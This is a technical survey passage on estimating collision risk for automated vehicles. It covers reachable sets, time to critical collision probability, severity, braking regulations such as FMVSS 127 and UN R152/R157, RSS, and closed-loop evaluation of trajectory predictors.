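A forward reachable set contains every position and speed a car could reach in a given time if it braked, accelerated and steered within fixed limits. If the ego vehicle's path never meets this set, no collision is possible within those limits. Wang and colleagues allow braking of up to 5 m/s² and sideways acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s². Under these limits, the car in the highway scene could be partly in the ego vehicle's path 1.4 s from now, and if it also braked as hard as possible, the two would collide 2.3 s from now. A check covering the next 2 s therefore detects no possible collision, while one covering 3 s does. The 3 s check would also detect possible collisions with many cars that the ego vehicle safely overtakes.

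To avoid many of these alarms, Wang's team starts with a backward reachable set, which contains the situations in which the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision if the other driver always made the worst possible move. The set is smaller because it accounts for the ego vehicle's own braking and steering. The team computed it in advance for more than five million combinations of relative position, heading and speed. On the road, the program looks up the current situation within a few milliseconds and needs no further calculation if that situation lies outside the set.

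Otherwise, the program computes a forward reachable set in which every state has a probability. It divides the car's possible positions and speeds into about half a million cells. An LSTM predicts how likely the car is to change lanes and how strongly it will accelerate or brake, and the program uses this to move probability from cell to cell:

pₖ₊₁ = Φₖ · pₖ,

where pₖ lists the probabilities of all cells at step k, and Φₖ contains the probabilities of moving from one cell to another. The collision probability at each step is the total probability of the cells that the ego vehicle occupies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, had introduced this use of a learned prediction in place of fixed transition rules. The 2024 version adds the feedback on recent accuracy described earlier.

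highD contains no crashes to test the method on, so the team simulated them. One test resembles the highway scene, with speeds of 30 and 25 m/s, but the car is only 15 m ahead when it begins to cut in, and the vehicles crash. About 2.6 s before the crash, the new method put the collision probability at 0.20. Without feedback it was 0.10, and with fixed rules it was about 0.05. In a near miss, with the car driving at 27 m/s, the highest values were 0.03, 0.16 and more than 0.4. The learned forecast with feedback therefore gave an earlier warning of the crash and a smaller false alarm in the near miss. It also detected other simulated crashes earlier on average, although the paper gives their number as both 33 and 21. All these cut-ins followed the same model of a lane change, so they do not show how the method would cope with a more erratic driver.

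The method treats its time steps as independent, which in the highway example would give a collision probability of 0.633 by 5 s instead of the correct 0.5. It also needs powerful hardware, as the table shows. The computing time for three circles comes from *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). The methods ran on different computers and cover different periods, so their times are only roughly comparable.

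| Method | Period covered | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles per car (Tolksdorf and colleagues) | One moment | Never too low for a given forecast | 0.42 ms on a laptop |
| 2,000 sampled paths (Weiss and Behl) | 6 s | Standard deviation of at most 0.011 | 55 ms on a graphics card |
| Formula based on overlap probabilities (Weiss and Behl) | 6 s | Mean error of 0.065 | 1 ms on a graphics card |
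| Weighted reachable set (Wang and colleagues) | 2 s, in five steps | No comparison with exact values | 30–50 ms on an assumed high-end graphics card |

Circles are by far the fastest for a single moment, but a planner that checks ten moments per second over 5 s needs 50 such calculations for each vehicle, which take about 21 ms if run one after another. The planner must then combine the 50 results correctly.

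### Time to critical collision probability

Schreier combines probability and time in one measure, the time to critical collision probability (TTCCP). It is the time until the collision probability reaches a chosen critical value:

TTCCP = the smallest t for which P(collision by t) ≥ P_crit.

With a critical value of 5%, the TTCCP in the highway example is the time t at which 0.30 × P(v ≥ 25/t) = 0.05. The probability given a lane change must therefore be 0.167, which corresponds to a closing speed of 5.73 m/s, so the TTCCP is 25 / 5.73, or about 4.4 s. This is shorter than the TTC of 5 s because the car may be closing faster than expected.

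The TTCCP also changes with the probability of a lane change. Before the car drifted toward the line, that probability was 10%, which gives a TTCCP of 5.0 s. For an average car in highD, the lane-change probability is 3%, so the collision probability can never reach 5%, and there is no TTCCP and no warning. TTC does not depend on the lane-change probability, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

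Overconfidence affects the TTCCP less than it affects the collision probability. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.75 m/s, the TTCCP rises only from 4.4 to 4.6 s, while the probability of a collision within 4 s falls by a factor of more than seven. The critical value has a larger effect on the TTCCP. At a critical value of 1%, the TTCCP is 3.9 s. Above 30%, there is no TTCCP, because the car may stay in its lane and the collision probability therefore never reaches the critical value.

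Schreier designed the TTCCP for scenes with several vehicles and uncertain maneuvers, where no formula gives the collision probability and the program must estimate it from the random simulations described earlier. If every vehicle's future motion were certain, the TTCCP would equal the TTC.

### Severity and expected harm

A 1% chance of hitting a stationary car at full speed is worse than a 1% chance of bumping into a car that is only slightly slower. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore define risk as expected severity, by adding a severity s to the collision integral:

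R = ∫ s(z) · p(z) dz, integrated over all collisions.

Here z contains the car's position, heading and speed.

Kinetic energy is a common basis for severity. When two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ collide at a closing speed v and stay together, the energy that goes into deforming them is

E = m₁m₂v² / (2(m₁ + m₂)).

For two cars of 1,500 kg and a closing speed of 5 m/s, this energy is 9.4 kJ. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the probability of a collision by 5 s is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the expected energy is 1.4 kJ. A 1% chance of hitting a stationary car at 30 m/s gives an expected energy of 3.4 kJ. This second collision is the greater risk because it is 15 times less likely but involves 36 times as much energy.

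The figure of 1.4 kJ is slightly too low because only cars that close at 5 m/s or more make contact by 5 s. Averaging the energy over these faster cars raises the expected value to 1.8 kJ. Tolksdorf and colleagues also average severity over the possible speeds, but they treat a car's speed and position as independent, so their calculation would not account for faster cars being more likely to make contact by then.

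Severity also depends on where the vehicles hit each other. In the method of Tolksdorf and colleagues, each circle represents the front, middle or rear of a car, and each pair of circles has its own weight. The weight is 20 when the front of one car hits the middle of another, 5 for a head-on collision, and 1 for most other combinations. In simulated side impacts at 50 km/h, the risk was highest when the other car hit the ego vehicle's door and 43% lower when it hit the rear. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose these weights to demonstrate the method and did not derive them from injury data. A planner can use the results to compare two plans, but not to calculate how many people would be hurt.

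Their energy formula also needs correction before anyone uses it on a highway. For a rear-end collision, it uses the difference between the squared speeds instead of the square of the closing speed. At 30 and 25 m/s, that gives 900 − 625 = 275 instead of 5² = 25, which makes the collision look 11 times as severe as it is. For head-on collisions, it adds the squared speeds, which underestimates the severity. This may help explain why the highest risk in their rear-end test was almost as high as in the head-on test, although the closing speed was 10 m/s in the rear-end test and 20 m/s in the head-on test.

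With three circles per car, estimating risk took 0.43 ms, only 0.01 ms longer than computing the collision probability without severity.

### Several vehicles

Suppose the ego vehicle faces a collision probability of 0.15 from the car behind the truck and 0.10 from a second car. If the two dangers are independent, the probability of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.235.

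If the two collisions exclude each other, for example because only one of the cars can move into the gap, the probability is 0.25. If the second car hits the ego vehicle only in futures where the first one does too, the probability is 0.15. We cannot tell which case applies from the separate probabilities, so an exact answer requires a joint prediction. Sampling from a joint prediction gives the right result in all three cases because the program counts the sampled futures that contain at least one collision.

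Weiss and Behl suggest handling several cars by summing their formula's integrand over the cars, which assumes independence, and leave interactions to later work. Expected severity is easier to combine because, if the harm of each collision is counted separately, the total risk is the sum of the risks from all vehicles, whether or not they influence one another. But a first collision changes the paths of the vehicles involved, and few forecasts cover what happens afterward.

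### The ego vehicle's assumed plan

Every figure so far depends on what the ego vehicle does. Weiss and Behl condition the collision probability on the ego vehicle's trajectory, and Wang and colleagues assumed in 2022 that this trajectory is known in advance. A collision probability therefore describes a plan in a given situation, and different plans in the same situation can have very different probabilities.

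In the highway scene, the probability of a collision within 5 s is 0.15 if the ego vehicle stays at 30 m/s. If it brakes lightly from now, at 1 m/s², the gap after 5 s is 12.5 m larger, and a collision by then would require an initial closing speed of at least 7.5 m/s. The probability of this is 0.0004 given a lane change and about 0.0001 overall, which is less than a thousandth of the probability without braking.

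This calculation leaves the chance of a lane change at 0.30. Even if the larger gap raised that chance to 0.50, the collision probability would be only about 0.0002. In denser traffic, the other driver's reaction could matter much more, and the program would need a new forecast for each candidate plan.

The ego vehicle also does not follow its plan exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a margin around the planned path to account for this, which raises the calculated collision probability because the ego vehicle is treated as taking up more space.

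When a human drives, the program has no plan and must assume one. If it assumes constant speed, it overestimates the risk when the driver has already noticed the danger and is about to brake. If it assumes that the driver will brake in time, the estimated risk stays low even when the driver is looking at a phone.

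## Using risk estimates to warn, brake and plan

Developers have to choose a threshold, the collision probability above which the ego vehicle acts, because a 15% chance of a collision does not by itself determine what the vehicle should do. If the vehicle brakes hard for a car that then stays in its lane, it jolts its passengers, and a driver close behind may run into it.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

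Let p be the probability of a collision if the vehicle does nothing. C_miss is the cost of a collision that an intervention would have prevented, and C_false is the cost of an unnecessary intervention. On average, intervening is cheaper if p · C_miss exceeds (1 − p) · C_false, so the threshold is

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless hard braking, the threshold for braking is a collision probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A needless warning is less bad than needless braking, so a system can warn at a lower probability than it brakes.

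Braking hard at once, as this rule requires, would be a mistake in the highway scene. The 15% estimate assumes that the ego vehicle never brakes, but it can watch the other car for another second and still avoid a collision by braking gently. The formula applies only at the last moment when an intervention can still work. Before then, the ego vehicle must choose between acting immediately and waiting for better information.

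Dangerous situations are so rare that even a good detector's warnings are usually false. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million cut-ins, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 warnings are correct, or about one in 106. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

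If a missed collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a false warning, these warnings would still be worthwhile on average, because one in 106 is correct, well above the 0.1% needed. But that ratio does not stay fixed. A driver who has heard a hundred false warnings may ignore the next warning or switch the system off, and then correct warnings no longer prevent collisions. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking for cars and vans, mentions this danger.

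### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in the eCFR, requires new cars and light trucks to warn the driver and brake automatically at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must avoid all contact.

| Test | Speed of the tested car | Other road user |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Stationary |
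| Slower car ahead | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 20 km/h |
| Braking car ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Same speed, 12–40 m ahead, then brakes at 0.3–0.5 g |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | 5 or 8 km/h |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h |

In every car-to-car test, the other car is already in the same lane. None of these tests includes a cut-in, so a car could pass them all and still react late to the car behind the truck.

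Two further tests check for false alarms at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. These tests can expose a system that mistakes metal or roadside cars for obstacles, but two scenes are too few to show how often it will brake needlessly over thousands of hours of driving. False alarms also matter more under this standard because manufacturers may not let drivers turn the system off, with a few exceptions such as towing.

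The standard is to apply from September 2029, but NHTSA proposes postponing it to September 2031 for large manufacturers in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026. Preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. The carmakers' trade association sued over the standard in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since that February, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The association's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. In Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech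 in New Cars*, a safety group calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Almost all new US cars already have some form of automatic braking, under a voluntary pledge by 20 manufacturers. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system need only cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better, but a specification sheet that lists automatic braking is weak evidence of what a car can avoid at highway speed.

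### UN rules and the horizon of a braking system

UN Regulation No. 152 covers speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and, unlike the US standard, allows some impacts at the upper end of that range. Its definition of emergency braking in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) includes systems that only reduce a collision's severity. GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R152* (2020) records that UN members have since added a test with a bicycle. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* covers the same kinds of collision and applies to new models from November 2027.

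False alarms have been a problem for this regulation too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan objected that the regulation's false-reaction tests came from the rules for heavy highway vehicles and that nobody had checked whether they suited cars in cities. A later amendment revised the tests.

An emergency braking system needs only a short forecast. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) defines emergency braking as a braking demand of at least 5 m/s² and would require a warning at least 0.8 s earlier, if there is time. Suppose the car in the highway scene has moved left in front of the ego vehicle and keeps its speed. As calculated earlier, braking at 5 m/s² must begin half a second before contact. The warning is then due 1.3 s before contact, when the gap is 6.5 m. Assuming constant velocity is usually accurate enough over 1.3 s.

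UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and the human need not watch the road. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h, which includes the highway scene. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed, provided that its sideways motion has been visible for at least 0.72 s and the time to collision, when it is about 30 cm over the line, exceeds

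v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The formula allows 0.35 s of delay and then braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m. A system can meet this requirement by reacting quickly once the car is drifting over the line, without having predicted the lane change.

Manufacturers publish little about the predictors in their production cars. Emergency braking can probably rely mainly on simple motion models, since the other car in every car-to-car test in the US rules stands still, keeps its speed or brakes steadily. Learned prediction is more useful for the tactical decisions of automated vehicles such as Waymo's, which have to choose a lane or a gap seconds in advance.

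Some research systems combine a learned model with a kinematic one. In *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*, Han, Cai and colleagues (2025) use an LSTM only for road users who are outside the lanes and have a long enough track. For everyone else, they predict motion with a kinematic model and a map. The system then computes a risk map for every half second ahead. On hazardous scenarios that the researchers designed themselves, this method was right in 95.83% of cases, compared with 62.50% for a time-to-collision rule. They do not give the number of scenarios, but 23 and 15 out of 24 would produce these percentages, so the test may have been small.

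### Planning for more than one future

The simplest planner takes the most probable prediction for each road user and treats it as certain. In the highway scene, the car has a 70% chance of staying in its lane, so this planner passes at full speed without preparing for the other 30%. If the probability of a lane change rises from 49% to 51%, the plan switches abruptly from passing to braking.

A planner can instead look for the fastest or most comfortable plan whose collision probability stays below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.1% over 5 s, it rejects holding a steady 30 m/s, which has a 15% probability of collision, and accepts braking lightly at 1 m/s², which has a probability of about 0.01%. In dense traffic, there may be no plan that meets the limit, and the planner then needs another rule for choosing one.

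Minimizing risk always gives an answer. Since the safest plan is often to stay parked, the planner has to weigh risk against progress:

cost = w · risk + lost progress,

where the weight w expresses how much delay the developers accept for a given reduction in risk.

The result also depends on whose risk the planner counts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. One version of their planner minimized only the ego vehicle's risk. A second also counted the risk as other road users would estimate it, for example a driver who has the ego vehicle in a blind spot. Compared with the first version, the second raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk for each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. A third version, which ignored the ego vehicle's risk, had the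 highest total risk because it put the ego vehicle in so much danger. These percentages may not carry over to real traffic, because the other vehicles never reacted to the ego vehicle and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about it.

Contingency planning makes use of the fact that the ego vehicle will soon know more. The planner chooses one first action u₀ and a separate continuation uₖ for each predicted future k, with probability wₖ. It minimizes

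c(u₀) + w₁ · c(u₁) + w₂ · c(u₂) + …,

where c is the cost of each part, and every continuation must be safe in its own future.

Suppose the car might immediately move in front of the ego vehicle and brake at 2 m/s². To avoid a collision, the ego vehicle would then have to brake at 2.5 m/s² if it starts now, 3.3 m/s² if it waits one second, and 5.7 m/s² if it waits two. A contingency plan could therefore keep 30 m/s for one second and then either pass or brake firmly. A single plan that had to be safe whether the car moved over or stayed behind the truck would give up the pass immediately, although 70% of drivers in the car's position stay behind the truck.

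The method works only if the sensors can tell the futures apart by the time the plan branches. A car that needs three seconds to change lanes moves about 1.2 m sideways in the first second, which the sensors can detect. If the car starts to move sideways only after that, the ego vehicle has to replan with less room. Each additional future adds a continuation to compute, so planners usually keep only a few.

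### An emergency steering experiment

Few teams have tested risk-based decisions in a real car. *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes track tests with a pedestrian dummy that moved out from behind an obstruction. The car drove at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) and the dummy moved at 1.67 m/s. When the program detected a coming collision, it generated braking and steering maneuvers, estimated the expected severity of each and chose the least risky option, which could be to drive on. Steering maneuvers had to keep the car in its lane, and a limit on how fast the car could turn kept it controllable for a human driver.

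The program predicted the pedestrian's path with an LSTM, or by assuming constant velocity if it had fewer than three observations. Because real tracks are noisy, the team trained a second LSTM on data with added noise. On pedestrians from Waymo's dataset, noise like that measured in the car raised the first network's error at 1.1 s by 461% and the second's by 65%. The program switched to the second network when the tracking looked unreliable.

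Calculating and assessing one steering path took about 1.1 ms, so the car could compare about 120 of them in each planning cycle of 200 ms. The main tests had three settings:

| Situation | Desired response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy visible early | Brake | Avoided the collision by braking in 64.7% of runs |
| Dummy visible late | Steer | Avoided the collision by steering in 88.2% of runs |
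| Dummy passes just in front of the car | Drive on | Intervened needlessly in 50% of runs |

Steering helped most where there was little time to brake. In runs that allowed only one type of maneuver, braking avoided more collisions when the dummy was visible early, and steering avoided more when the obstruction stood 1.5 m from the lane. At 1 m, steering avoided a single collision. When a collision still happened, braking always reduced the impact speed, and steering always turned a frontal impact into a side impact.

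The researchers defend the false alarms as caution in close encounters. How much these alarms would matter on the road depends on how common such encounters are. If pedestrians passed closely in front of the car 1,000 times for every real collision course, the system would intervene needlessly about 500 of those times.

To save time, the program estimated risk only if a single predicted path led to a collision. If that path narrowly missed the car, the program did not evaluate the less likely paths that hit it. With more computing power, it could do without this shortcut. In simulation, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that removing the shortcut made the program's decisions considerably more robust to uncertain predictions.

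### Safeguards that do not trust the predictor

All these planners depend on the predicted probabilities. An overconfident predictor can make a dangerous plan look safe, so some developers add a check that uses only physical limits and traffic rules.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed the best-known set of such rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its following distance is long enough for the ego vehicle to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as the rules assume possible:

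d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_t² / (2b_t).

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_t the other car's. During the response time ρ, the ego vehicle may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than b_t. With speeds of 30 and 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², ego braking of 5 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the distance is

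d = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 39.1 ≈ 72 m.

The gap in the highway scene is 25 m. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so this gap is acceptable while the car stays in its lane. If the car moves left, RSS requires a gap of 72 m, which is 47 m more than there is. In the same scene, UN Regulation No. 157 required the ego vehicle to avoid a collision if the gap was at least 3.8 m. The required gaps differ so much mainly because the regulation assumes the car keeps its speed after cutting in, while RSS assumes it may brake as hard as it can.

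Worst-case reachable sets apply the same idea to any road layout. The ego vehicle carries out a new plan only if it also has a fallback, such as braking to a stop, that avoids every position other road users could reach within set limits. Otherwise, it carries out the last fallback it verified. Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. Even if the car moved into the left lane instantly, braking would remain a safe fallback as long as the gap was at least 12.5 m, which is true for the next 2.5 s.

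After that, the ego vehicle is committed to passing, and no fallback covers every move another driver could physically make. For example, a driver could swerve into the ego vehicle while the two are side by side. The ego vehicle can pass only if it assumes that other drivers will not do this.

IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, lists what a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users in common situations, including how hard they may brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators, so two vehicles can both follow the standard and keep very different distances from other traffic.

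### Too cautious for real traffic?

Critics object that such rules make a vehicle too cautious for traffic with human drivers. With the values above, a vehicle following another at 30 m/s needs a gap of 55 m, or 1.8 s. On a busy highway, other drivers will move into a gap that long. Each time, the vehicle has to drop back, which slows the traffic behind it and may provoke risky overtaking.

Defenders of RSS reply that the caution comes from the chosen values, not the method. If the ego vehicle can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², like the car ahead, the required distance in the highway scene falls from 72 m to 36 m. Under RSS, the ego vehicle is also not at fault when another driver cuts the gap short. It must still avoid a collision if it can, but it may restore the distance without an emergency stop.

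The reply is right about the method, but the method still needs a threshold. Assuming weaker braking by others, or stronger braking by the ego vehicle, means accepting a collision when the assumption is false, and someone has to decide how rare those cases must be. The guarantee also does not hold for some time after an ordinary cut-in. If the car moves left at once and the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² until their speeds match, the gap after 5 s is 12.5 m, while the RSS distance at 25 m/s is 41 m. Until the ego vehicle has dropped back that far, its safety depends on a prediction that the car ahead will not brake hard.

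## Testing predictors and risk estimates

Engineers can test a predictor in open loop, by comparing its forecasts with recorded motion, or in closed loop, where a vehicle uses the forecasts to plan its driving, usually in simulation, and a bad forecast can end in a collision. Prediction leaderboards use open-loop tests because they are easy to run and repeat, but a high rank means safer driving only if predictors that do well in open-loop tests also do well in closed-loop tests.

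### From smaller errors to safer driving

To compare the two, Bouzidi and colleagues trained three attention-based predictors (MTR, Wayformer and the much smaller AutoBot) and a cut-down version of each. They added kinematic predictors and an "oracle", which gives the planner the recorded future motion of every other road user and so has no prediction error.

All of these were tested in 50 simulated 15 s scenes from nuPlan. At some point in each scene, the ego vehicle and another road user were due to reach the same spot within 3 s of each other, as happens at merges, lane changes and crossings. Each predictor was paired with two planners, one that uses only the most probable future of each road user and a contingency planner of the kind described earlier. nuPlan scores the driving from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and time to collision. A scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision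 or leaves the drivable area.

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | minADE in simulation | Score, single-future planner | Score, contingency planner | Scenes with collisions (single-future / contingency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 6 / 1 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 6 / 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 8 / 1 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 7 / 3 |
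| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 5 / 2 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 7 / 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 7 / 2 |
| Kinematic | – | 1.52–2.93 m | 0.697 | 0.748 | 9 / 2 |

The single-future planner still caused collisions in six scenes when an oracle gave it perfect forecasts, probably because its cost function discourages coming close to other road users without forbidding it. With the same forecasts, the contingency planner caused a collision in only one scene. Since the oracle supplies a single future, this improvement must come from parts of the planner's design other than preparing for several futures, such as its search for free corridors.

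The choice of planner affected the scores more than the choice of learned predictor. Switching to the contingency planner raised the learned predictors' scores by 0.12 to 0.23, while the best and worst of them differed by only 0.06 with that planner. Some of the added safety came from the ego vehicle driving 6 to 16% more slowly.

The contingency planner drove better with MTR-Mini than with MTR, although MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters. It also scored slightly higher with AutoBot-Mini than with AutoBot, even though AutoBot-Mini's error was twice AutoBot's on data like that used for training. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that the larger networks fit the peculiarities of their training data. MTR and MTR-Mini had the same error across nuPlan as a whole, so the larger model's advantage disappeared on new data.

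These results show that a few centimeters of added accuracy is a weak reason to choose a model seven times as large. With the contingency planner, driving quality stayed about the same in scenes with an average error of up to about 1.3 m and fell clearly only with the kinematic predictors. The results don't prove that small models are safer, because with 50 scenes, the difference between MTR's four collisions and MTR-Mini's one could easily be due to chance.

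Forecasts that change from one moment to the next can also make a planner that follows only the most probable future switch back and forth between plans. AutoBot was far more accurate than constant velocity but had a much lower score with this type of planner. Its successive forecasts differed about five times as much as those of the kinematic predictors. A displacement error measured once per scene does not capture these changes.

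### Traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle

In these simulations, Bouzidi and colleagues had all other road users repeat their recorded motion so that every predictor was tested in the same traffic. In the highway scene, however, the replayed car would pull out at the same moment whether the ego vehicle slowed down or accelerated, so the test cannot show whether slowing down encourages the other driver to change lanes.

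Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, used simulated city traffic that reacts to the automated car. They trained eight predictors, ranging from constant velocity to attention-based networks, on recordings from the simulator and drove 50 scenarios with each. Their driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. They measured safety by counting how often another road user came within 1 m of the car, because their more advanced planner rarely caused collisions.

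Tran and colleagues' figures imply that, for the simpler planner, the error on recorded traffic had almost no correlation with the driving score. For the more advanced planner, the correlation was about +0.65, so driving tended to be better with less accurate predictors. With only eight predictors, this could be chance. When they instead measured the errors during the simulated drives, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51, so smaller errors did go with better driving. They attribute most of the difference to how each predictor changes the ego vehicle's behavior, which in turn changes the behavior of everyone nearby.

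Computing time also mattered because the advanced planner has to evaluate many possible futures before a deadline, and a slow predictor leaves it less time. In real time, constant velocity scored 0.753, while HiVT, a network that takes 24 times as long to make a forecast, scored 0.616. When the simulation ran at a thirtieth of real speed, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Most of the real-time gap was therefore due to HiVT's slowness, but even with plenty of time it did not beat constant velocity.

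The two studies' results differ on forecasts that fluctuate. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between fluctuation and driving performance. In their tests, the planners controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a fixed route, which may have made them less sensitive to forecasts that jump from side to side.

More recent work trains predictors in a closed loop. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained a network to predict the ego vehicle's own path. During training, a simulated vehicle follows the predicted path for two seconds. The network then has to predict a path back to the recorded route from wherever the vehicle ended up. Ordinary training never includes such situations, because every recorded track starts from a position a human driver chose.

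The table shows how often the ego vehicle collided during six simulated seconds, depending on how often the network made a new plan.

| Scene and training | One plan for 6 s | New plan every 1 s | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, ordinary training | 2.98% | 2.74% | 3.95% |
| nuScenes, closed-loop training | 2.91% | 2.00% | 3.10% |
| Frankfurt intersection, ordinary training | 1.43% | 10.13% | 14.04% |
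| Frankfurt intersection, closed-loop training | 1.31% | 2.08% | 5.81% |

At the intersection, frequent replanning made the ordinary network almost ten times as likely to collide, even though it should help a vehicle respond to others. Each new plan started from a position that was slightly wrong because of the previous one, and the errors built up. On nuScenes, both versions stayed equally close to the recorded route, so displacement error would have shown no difference between them. The experiment tests driving more than it tests predicting other vehicles, and the surrounding traffic only replayed its recorded motion during testing.

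For planners, some open-loop scores are more informative than displacement error. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores safety and progress, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two benchmarks ranked eight planners similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Among seven planners with known displacement errors, error did not correlate significantly with driving score. The sample was small, the planners had different training data, and the comparison did not directly test forecasts of other vehicles.

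Displacement error and other open-loop measures are still useful for comparing versions of one model, though less so for choosing between models of different types. In the Waymo scaling experiments described earlier, models of the same type drove better in simulation as their prediction loss fell.

### Moving to other datasets and cities

A predictor may also fail when it is used somewhere new. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted three datasets to a common format and trained the same models on each. The models predicted 6 s of motion from 2 s of history. The table shows the brier-minFDE of one model, MTR (lower is better).

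| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 tracks) | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Every model trained on a single dataset did worse on the other two than the models trained on those datasets. On Waymo's data, the nuScenes model had more than three times the error of the Waymo model. The number of training examples explains only part of these differences. When Feng and colleagues cut every training set to 30,000 examples, the model trained on Waymo data still had the best average result across the three datasets, probably because the Waymo data contains about twice as large a share of turns.

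Datasets also differ in how their publishers label and smooth the tracks, which could cause some of the loss. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test within nuPlan, using 10,000 examples from each of three cities. AutoBot's error rose from 2.2 in Boston, where it had trained, to 3.4 in Singapore and 4.1 in Pittsburgh. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, but the error rose more in Pittsburgh, so the side of the road does not fully explain the increases.

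The 2024 results are partly out of date for models trained on a broad mix of data. Bouzidi and colleagues trained on four datasets together and found that accuracy fell much less on nuPlan, which they had left out of training. Wayformer's minADE rose from 0.50 to 0.57 m and MTR's from 0.60 to 0.64 m. But in the 50 interactive scenes, the errors were 0.87 and 0.94 m, about 50% higher than on nuPlan as a whole. With enough varied training data, the kind of situation may affect accuracy more than the city does.

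### Changing one part of a scene

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a change in results. Engineers can find a specific weakness by altering only one part of a recorded scene.

*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) tests predictors by changing the shape of the road in recorded scenes. A program searches for changes, such as an added bend, that keep the road physically drivable but cause a predictor to send the vehicle off it. The best models made no off-road predictions on the original scenes, but for more than 60% of those scenes the program found an altered version that caused one. Similar roads exist in the real world, and training on the altered scenes cut the rate of off-road predictions by 30 to 40%.

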